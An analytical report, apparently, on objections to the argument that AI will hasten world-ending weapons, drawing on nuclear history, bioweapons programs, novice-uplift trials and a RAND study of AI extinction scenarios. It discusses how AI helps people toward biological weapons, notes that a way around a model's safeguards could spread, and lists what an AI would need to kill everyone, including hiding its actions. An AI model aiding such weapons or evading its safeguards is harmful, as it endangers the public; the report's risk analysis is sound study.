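# Objections to the argument that AI will lead to world-ending weapons

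## The argument and the objections AI Impacts lists

The catastrophic tools argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is an existential risk because it will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, such as engineered plagues, and make them available to more people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's influence over its future. The argument differs from the better-known worry that AI systems will escape human control, because even an AI that does exactly what its users want could help some of them make something dangerous, deliberately or by mistake.

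AI Impacts is a research project that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and Grace leads its research. The project describes public discussion of these questions as fragmented and of limited credibility, and tries to set out the considerations clearly for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. On 14 August 2024, Grace and Nathan Young posted *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a snapshot of a page from the project's wiki, and asked readers what they thought of it. Each entry has a numbered summary and some "selected counterarguments", and most also name people who have discussed the argument favorably. The ten are meant as different lines of reasoning, though Grace and Young warn that several describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. Each objection is only a line or two long and comes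 without evidence, so an objection may look weak on the list only because nobody there developed it.

### The premises and the two main objections

AI Impacts' wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the argument three premises: (1) there appear to be technologies other than AI that would endanger humanity if someone developed them, (2) AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies, and (3) AI will markedly widen access to them. The conclusion is that AI development poses an existential risk.

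The entry's only historical example is meant to support the argument, and it appears in the caption to a photograph of a 1953 nuclear test in Nevada. AI Impacts notes there that the physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. It suggests that if far more intelligence went into research, several other discoveries that could end the world might follow within a short time.

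The premises don't quite match, because the one about danger concerns technologies that threaten humanity as a whole, while the two about AI concern "harmful" technologies in general. AI could speed up many harmful technologies without bringing anyone closer to one that could end humanity. This leaves room for one of the two objections AI Impacts lists, that technologies catastrophic enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. If such weapons are decades off, the objection means only that the danger comes later, and how reassuring that is depends on what people do with the time.

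The other objection is that developing a potentially catastrophic technology does not clearly make its deployment, meaning its actual use, highly likely. It is aimed at the phrase "if developed" in the premise about danger, which moves from a weapon's existence to a threat without mentioning anyone who would use it. As worded, though, the objection disputes a stronger claim than the conclusion, which is only that there is a risk. Even a small chance of use would count when human survival is at stake. To defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that use is very unlikely, whoever comes to hold the weapon.

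### Four versions of the argument

A longer wiki page, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, splits the argument into four versions ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The page is marked as incomplete and under active work, and Grace last edited it on 9 August 2024, before the snapshot went out. Its omissions may therefore be unfinished work and should not be read as concessions.

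The simplest version of the argument concerns faster discovery. People can already foresee some technologies that would threaten humanity, such as molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues, so there are probably others, perhaps in weapons, computer attacks or ways of manipulating people. AI will likely bring all of them sooner, which makes the risks more threatening. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours also stresses unforeseen technologies, noting that scientists first theorized nuclear weapons only twelve years before the first atomic bombs. But it thinks that even the most damaging cyberattacks would fall well short of extinction, and that any existential danger from them would most likely come through something else, such as a nuclear arsenal or a bioweapon.

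AI Impacts lists the objection to this version that if AI supplies more general cognitive labor, it should also speed up the work that protects people. This challenges the claim that sooner is worse. Weapons that arrive early are dangerous because people are unprepared for them, so if preparation speeds up as much as weapons development does, an early arrival need not be worse than a late one. The objection doesn't establish whether preparation would keep pace with the weapons.

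The next version borrows the idea of a "vulnerable world". Some technologies might give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else the means to defend themselves. Some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk destroying it for other ends. Advanced AI may be such a technology or may produce one. (Strictly, only the second possibility belongs to the catastrophic tools argument, which is about technologies other than AI.)

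*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual",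 would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. No single bomber could bring down civilization, but among billions of people there would plausibly be hundreds who would each destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and together they would bring civilization down. A weapon able to kill billions from a single release could be much harder to make and still leave the world vulnerable, because one success would be enough. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that don't depend on such people. Technologies could give states an incentive to strike first, or give millions of ordinary actors an incentive to cause small harms that add up.

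The idea predates its name. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, traces an early form of it to a 1945 House of Lords speech in which Bertrand Russell wondered whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself.

The hypothesis supports the catastrophic tools argument less than the shared name suggests. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Either would be terrible, but humanity could survive it. Bostrom mentions a separate hypothesis about existential catastrophe but mostly uses the lower threshold. The paper also doesn't try to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

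AI Impacts lists two objections to the vulnerable world version of the argument. The first is that the considerations seem to raise the chance of such a scenario, but it is not clear by how much. The second is that many technologies speed up technological progress, so AI may be no worse than others. The second objection contradicts none of the premises, because even if the danger is real and AI adds to it, one can still ask why AI deserves more blame than other aids to research. It resembles the complaint that the argument would condemn technology in general.

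The third version of the argument concerns labor. Large projects have so far needed many people, which has hindered projects that most people would refuse to join. It has hindered even more those that others would work to stop, and the page gives genocide as an example. If AI lets large projects go ahead with very few human participants, this constraint weakens. Of the four versions, this one is the most relevant to deployment, since anyone recruited to a murderous project might refuse or inform on the rest. The only objection listed is that the argument identifies an effect and "says nothing about its strength". The objection is fair, because the premises do not establish whether a world-ending project would lack willing people or things AI cannot supply.

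The last, very brief version is that AI will accelerate the discovery of powerful technologies, and that the more of these there are, the greater the risk of a catastrophic accident. AI Impacts lists no objection to it. Bostrom gives a real example of such an accident. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout accidentally poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Doubts about whether people would choose to use a weapon do little to weaken this version, because an accident requires no such choice. Doubts about feasibility do apply, and so does the hope that AI will speed up protective work.

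The AI Impacts pages omit two kinds of argument that others have made at length. The first concerns the offense–defense balance, the cost of a given attack compared with the cost of defending against it. AI Impacts mentions protective work and the possible lack of defensive capabilities but never compares the costs. The second uses the historical record of which states and groups held nuclear or biological weapons and what they did with them, which is directly relevant to whether development leads to deployment.

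### Who favors the argument

The wiki lists Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio as people who "probably endorse" the argument. AI Impacts' blog snapshot, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, uses the softer wording "favorably discussed". According to a footnote there, Young puts an 80 percent probability on each person having endorsed the argument when quoted, though they may have thought another argument stronger. The original passages support these attributions to varying degrees.

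Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The quoted lines warn that AI could "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc", which is close to the premise about access. But Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted risks by how soon they might arrive. The misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, especially through biology, was a medium-term risk, two to three years off. Amodei used the term "existential risk" only in the long-term group, for the possibility that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might itself threaten humanity. The testimony backs the premises about AI and stops short of the conclusion. (Amodei returned to the subject in a 2026 essay.)

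Karnofsky comes closest to endorsing the argument. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Karnofsky argued that AI might speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies, and that in the wrong hands these could do "nearly limitless" damage, with possibly permanent effects on the whole world. The wiki's quotation ends there. Two sentences later, Karnofsky adds that misuse should not dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies, which is close to one of AI Impacts' own objections.

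The Bengio passage probably should not be on the list, because it is poor evidence that he found the argument persuasive, though he may well have. It comes from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review by 75 experts that Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the Chair's views. According to the passage, some experts were concerned about AI and weapons, but there was "no strong evidence" that the systems of the time posed this risk. The few studies available did not clearly show uplift, which would mean that people did better with AI than with other resources such as the internet. The passage does include a warning that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out.

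The passage is also dated. According to a press release for the 2026 edition of the report, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, several companies released models in 2025 with heightened safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This falls well short of showing that the models could help someone develop a weapon capable of ending humanity.

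### A complaint about the objections

On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, one commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* called the listed counterarguments "consistently bad" and suspected that AI Impacts had not been talking to good critics. The commenter singled out the claim, in the entry on catastrophic tools, that extinction-level technologies may not be feasible soon. The commenter argued that the idea that AI will have no applications in bioweapons is very easy to dismiss, because AI systems that predict protein structures already exist, and named autonomous weapons and logistics as other obvious uses.

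This reply doesn't address the objection, which is that it is unlikely anyone will soon be able to make a weapon that kills everybody. That could be true even if AI can help someone make a weapon, because a tool can be useful to a bioweapons program without bringing a weapon that kills everybody any closer. The commenter admitted to having no better counterargument. Still, the objection is so short that it can easily be mistaken for a much cruder one, as it was here.

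### What the conclusion needs

For the argument to end in an existential catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. A weapon or technology able to end humanity is possible.
2. AI brings it within someone's reach.
3. Someone uses it, or releases it by accident.
4. Defenses fail.
5. Humanity does not recover.

This report, not AI Impacts, arranges the argument as a chain, to show which link each objection addresses. Doubts about feasibility concern the first two links, doubts about deployment concern the third, and the point about protective work mainly concerns the fourth. The objections that the effect has no stated size and that AI may be no worse than other technologies concern how much AI adds to the risk.

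The chance of the whole chain for any one weapon is the product of the chances of its five steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the whole chain would have about a 3 percent chance. An objection can therefore lower the risk substantially without making any step impossible, and several moderate objections together can lower it a great deal. But there may be many such weapons and many years in which to try them, which would raise the total risk. AI's own share of the danger is the difference between the total risk with AI and the total without it, which nobody on these pages tries to estimate. No objection on either AI Impacts page concerns the last step, whether the survivors of even a very great catastrophe would recover.

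## Whether weapons that exist get used

AI Impacts raises the objection that developing a weapon need not lead to its use. Nuclear and biological weapons are the obvious cases to test this against, because states have held both for decades and have rarely used either.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki remains the only use of nuclear weapons in war, as Chatham House noted in *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025). Few people expected it to remain the only one. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote in the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find the statement extravagant.

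Deterrence explains part of the record, since the United States and the Soviet Union each expected a first strike to bring nuclear retaliation. It can't easily explain why nuclear powers also held back in wars against opponents with no bomb, even wars they lost, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Schelling attributes much of this restraint to a taboo. In 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already complaining about the taboo and wanted to end it. By 1964 President Johnson was speaking of "19 peril-filled years" without a nuclear attack, as if they were an achievement to protect.

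Scholars still disagree about how much the nuclear taboo matters. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews survey experiments in which Americans considered hypothetical nuclear strikes. One group of researchers found that moral norms constrained people only weakly, but another reran the experiment with changes and found that norms against targeting civilians had a significant effect. Goddard and Larkin add that the likelihood of future use depends on why leaders have held back so far. If the main reason is that nuclear weapons kill so many civilians, small and accurate warheads could make use more likely. If leaders regard any nuclear weapon as illegitimate, accuracy should matter much less.

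The taboo against using nuclear weapons may also be weak evidence that new weapons would go unused. It grew out of revulsion at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it formed only after the weapon had been used. A weapon that killed everyone the first time it was used would leave no one to form such a taboo.

Another explanation is that the materials are scarce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, said on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and that the technology for producing it is expensive and hard to hide. This explains why so few have ever had nuclear weapons, but it is not evidence that those without them would have shown restraint.

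Schelling hoped that even terrorists who built a nuclear bomb would decide that threatening to use it was more useful than using it. Building the bomb would require many qualified people to work in seclusion for months, with little to talk about except what it was for, and he hoped those conversations would lead them to that conclusion. His hope depends on the project needing many people, and in one of AI Impacts' versions of the argument, AI could remove that need.

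Nuclear weapons have sometimes come close to being used. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced to charge its batteries, and American ships and planes confronted it with searchlights and cannon fire. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which drew on the recollections of Soviet submariners, Captain Valentin Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer blocking the stairway delayed Savitsky, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signaling and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Some details remain uncertain, because the crew members who described the order had not witnessed the exchange, and Arkhipov's only public account omits his part in it.

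The other famous case involved no fighting. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center of the Soviet early-warning system, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system reported an American missile launch, but Petrov suspected an error and reported a false alarm. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* confirms that the satellite system had malfunctioned. Neither incident was certain to end in nuclear war, but deterrence and taboo offer little protection when an officer thinks the other side has already attacked.

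### Biological weapons programs

The United States ran a large biological weapons program until 1969, and the Soviet Union ran one until the early 1990s. There is no good evidence that either country used its biological weapons in a major war, though Japan used such weapons in China during the Second World War. It is hard to know how much the American and Soviet governments were showing restraint. American officials disagreed about whether the weapons had any military use, according to the Arms Control Association's book review *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). Commanders may have left them in storage because they preferred more effective weapons.

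The weapons were also hard to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries and concluded that the main barrier was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put in writing. She told Hear This Idea that one Soviet facility, staffed by leading virologists, needed about five years to acquire the expertise, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. The Americans, who started from nothing, said it took them about two decades. In her view, only these two states ever succeeded, and only to a limited degree. One former Soviet scientist told her that a terrorist group could easily make such a weapon, but he changed his mind after she asked him to go through the work stage by stage.

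Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that covert programs have the most difficulty, because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading among the people doing the work. According to George Mason University (2024), she still thought in January 2024 that AI did not overcome this barrier, because new tools require new expertise. AI has improved a great deal since then, so her judgment is best read as a view of the AI of that time.

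Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse but lacked the skill to do so. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is based on extensive interviews with members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, calls the cult's biological weapons program the most extensive yet found outside a state. The program had millions of dollars to spend, and its head had done doctoral studies in virology, but the cult released what it had made on several occasions and no one seems to have fallen ill. Bleek judges that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, it would have faced several others. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

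Aum, which people often cite as a reassuring case, is reassuring about whether groups can build such weapons but close to the opposite about whether they would use them. The cult used everything it had, and when its biological weapons failed it turned to nerve gas, killing people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bleek finds that moral inhibitions seem to have played little role and that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Aum is also evidence against Schelling's hope about long arguments among the bomb-makers, because about a dozen insiders carried out the crimes themselves, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for.

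### How much the record can show

The fact that nobody has built or used a weapon is weaker evidence that nobody will when few actors have had the chance. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made this point in a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), which argued that deaths in war, relative to population, show almost no long-run trend since 1400 despite enormous changes in technology. Branwen replied that such data cannot show that far worse weapons are impossible. Physicists conceived of nuclear weapons much more destructive than any that states built. In Branwen's view, these were technically feasible but went unbuilt because they had no practical use for "normal, non-insane people", who expect to go on living on the same planet. The billions of people who never built one add little evidence, because perhaps fewer than ten states were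 ever in a position to consider it.

This reply is persuasive about the worst weapons, but the restraint it describes would not stop everyone. A government with territory, citizens and a future to lose has reason to avoid a weapon that is useful only for killing everyone, while someone who wants everyone dead does not. However, Schelling says that opponents of the neutron bomb kept it at the design stage under President Carter because it was small enough to be tempting, and they feared that using it would make larger nuclear weapons easier to use. Their rejection of a weapon for being too usable suggests that deliberate restraint also helped keep weapons from being used.

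The record is also short. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would still have been about 44 percent. The absence of a nuclear war therefore can't rule out a yearly risk that high.

Survivorship bias is a further problem. However high the odds of extinction were, living observers will always find that no weapon has yet caused it, because otherwise they would not be alive. But this bias affects only the inference about extinction. If a president had dropped a single atomic bomb in Korea, many people would have survived to record it, so the fact that no president did is evidence of restraint.

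### Motive and ability

The catastrophic tools argument is largely about who besides states might get such weapons. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Having one may even make having the other less likely. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly trained and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and patience. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. Amodei thinks they became famous because they were so unusual.

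AI could break this pattern by giving loners an expert's ability. Amodei is less concerned about a model reciting facts than about one guiding an ordinary person through a long process and helping when something goes wrong, much as technical support does. Many known terrorists have been fairly well educated, which is awkward for his account. Amodei answers that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed at them will be capable, even if most people with the motive are not. His point about selection is sound, but it doesn't establish how many people have the motive and lack the means, and he offers no estimate beyond "potentially a large number".

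People who could carry out such an attack may still not do it. Amodei considers this the best objection and says he has rarely seen it raised. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Even with an AI's help, it could take months, and most disturbed people would not persist that long. Amodei also notes that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift.

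Amodei grants all this and still calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, as the same fashions show. Ideological terrorists are often patient, and the September 11 hijackers put a great deal of time and effort into their plot. Even a rare motive needs to appear only once. He would bet against an attack as soon as many people can mount one, but across millions of people and several years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with deaths potentially in the millions or more. Such an attack could still fall far short of extinction, so his answer better supports the claim that someone will use a terrible weapon than the claim that anyone will use a world-ending one.

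### Many small chances

Amodei's "only once" is an argument about numbers, and an invented example makes it easier to judge. Suppose that N actors are each able to attempt a catastrophe over some period, that each succeeds with probability p, and that their results are independent. The chance that one particular actor does not succeed is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

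1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten actors and a p of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 0.1 percent, and with a million actors and a p of 1 in a million, about 63 percent. Each actor in the larger group is a hundred times less likely to succeed, yet the total risk is more than 600 times higher. The situation Branwen describes for nuclear weapons has roughly ten actors. Decades of restraint by so few governments are weak evidence of what would happen if a million people had the choice.

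AI Impacts rightly objects that the argument never states the size of its effect. If p for the million actors were 1 in 100 million, the total would be about 1 percent instead of 63 percent. Nobody has measured p or N, so the risk could be negligible or overwhelming, but the objection gives no reason to expect it to be small.

The assumption that actors succeed or fail independently may be wrong, because many could fail for the same reason, for instance that the weapon can't be made at all. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it is impossible for everyone, and a 10 percent chance that each of the million actors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Each actor's overall chance is still 1 in a million, but the chance that someone succeeds falls from 63 percent under independence to about 10 percent. Common causes can also make attacks more likely. One well-publicized attack may inspire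 others, and one way around an AI model's safeguards may help everyone who learns of it.

### Accidents

The reasons for restraint do little to prevent accidents. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. US intelligence attributed it to an accidental release from a biological weapons facility. This explanation was much debated in the early 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association, but later investigations confirmed the leak.

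The Soviet Union had not decided to attack anyone, and the victims were its own citizens. Deterrence and a taboo on use could have prevented the deaths only by persuading the government not to run the facility. The risk of a leak depends on how many such facilities exist, how long they operate and how carefully they are run, so the same formula applies with laboratories in place of attackers. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax does not readily spread from person to person, but a leak of something highly contagious might not.

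New holders of dangerous weapons also need time to learn to handle them carefully. Schelling says the United States did not realize until 1961 that nuclear warheads need exceptionally secure custody, against accidents as well as theft. By then it had owned them for about fifteen years. If AI brings dangerous technologies to many new holders at once, most of them will have only started to learn this.

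## Whether AI brings extinction-level weapons within reach

One objection is that extinction-level weapons may not be feasible soon. It raises two questions that need different evidence: whether AI lets more people make existing weapons, and whether any weapon could kill everyone.

### What novices can do with AI

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do more in a laboratory than a beginner without one.

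The research group Active Site tested this in a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received goals but no protocols, equipment training or human guidance. The LLMs ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

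Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the size of any effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

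There were other signs of modest help. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at one basic task about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief that AI was helping them fell over the weeks. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it some confidence that AI had no large effect on completing all three core tasks.

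Researchers at the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and elsewhere got a very different result for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

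Amodei gives a third figure, writing that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed that models might be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

These results conflict less than they seem to. A doubling is well within the Active Site interval, and a tripling is not far above it. The figure of 4.16 is well outside, but it measures the accuracy of answers, and a laboratory procedure has many steps that can fail even when the person doing it knows the right answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Amodei does not explain in the essay what counts as success, so his estimate is hard to compare with either study. All three figures are also ratios, which don't show the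 baseline, and tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves it very small.

### What has changed since the trial

The models in the Active Site trial are now well over a year old, and some of the participants' failures came from bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used both materials and a method that could have worked. Since 12 people finished the task, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent. In the original analysis, 56 people seemed to have chosen the right materials, which put the rate at 21 percent and made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Choosing the materials required no manual skill, and the 2026 models no longer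 make several of the older models' mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the people who chose the wrong materials or method might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway.

This weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument from tacit knowledge, which draws on the history of state weapons programs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic techniques in weeks, whereas the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and the paper argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics. The trial gives some reason to doubt that people working alone can learn the basics so easily. Half the participants were from biological fields, but after eight weeks with a full laboratory, only about one in seventeen had completed the core tasks.

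Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a much smaller trial in which 20 novices were asked to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, which Reflection was about to release, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The median score in both groups was zero. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but both groups had AI, so the trial can't show how either model compares with the internet alone. It shows only that most of these novices failed at the written task even with AI, and no one tried to carry the plans out.

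Tests of the models themselves have had mixed results. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) covers 149 changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2 percent at making such changes and following their consequences through later steps. But leading models match or exceed experts in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with software. *ABC-Bench* also reports that an AI model wrote and ran a procedure on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. If robots take over more of the bench work, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less.

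Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tests are no longer informative about AI progress. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real-world risk. But the pace of progress varies between releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology, but with no distinct step change over earlier models.

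Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains the most useful official judgment for the catastrophic tools argument, because it treats known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic judged in September that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The company has since released a successor. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the version open to everyone has strong biology safeguards and that vetted organizations can apply for the other version.

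Most of the trials concern novices, but experts may gain from AI too, and they already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) puts the number of cases at five. Research that could support a weapon may have a peaceful purpose, so these cases don't establish that anyone was building one.

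The evidence that AI widens access to known weapons is much stronger than in 2024, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, especially for laboratory work.

### Whether a weapon could kill everyone

Killing very many people is much easier than killing all of them. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Humanity's attempts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail.

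In a study published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could kill all humans, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong, using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as test cases.

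The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that much higher lethality was probably possible, but the attacker would still need some way to reach isolated communities. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, concludes that the researchers could not determine whether this was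 a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Vermeer's figure in effect assumes that the disease reaches everyone. Suppose instead that it kills 99.99 percent of those it infects, but isolation protects 1 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion from infection. About 83 million people would survive, nearly all of them because they never caught the disease. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of humanity to leave only 5,000 survivors. A pathogen's lethality in the people it infects is therefore a poor guide to whether it could cause extinction.

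The climate case was the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But industry can already make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the researchers said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. This counts against the claim that extinction-level technology is far off. People are protected in this case because someone would have to manufacture the gases on an enormous scale and hide the work from the rest of the world.

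According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these cases:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

The study is about an AI with the objective of killing everyone, whereas the catastrophic tools argument is mostly about people using weapons that AI helped them make. The study's estimates of what the weapons would do still apply, because fallout and disease do the same damage whoever is responsible. The four requirements apply less well to a human group, which would need less from AI because it could supply the objective and do physical work itself. But killing everyone would be harder for the group, since its members would be exposed to the same collapse as everyone else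 and would have to keep hunting survivors during it.

Vermeer also says that none of the study's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. If that is right, a laboratory leak could still kill a great many people, but anyone arguing that AI could lead to extinction by accident would have to point to some other kind of technology.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

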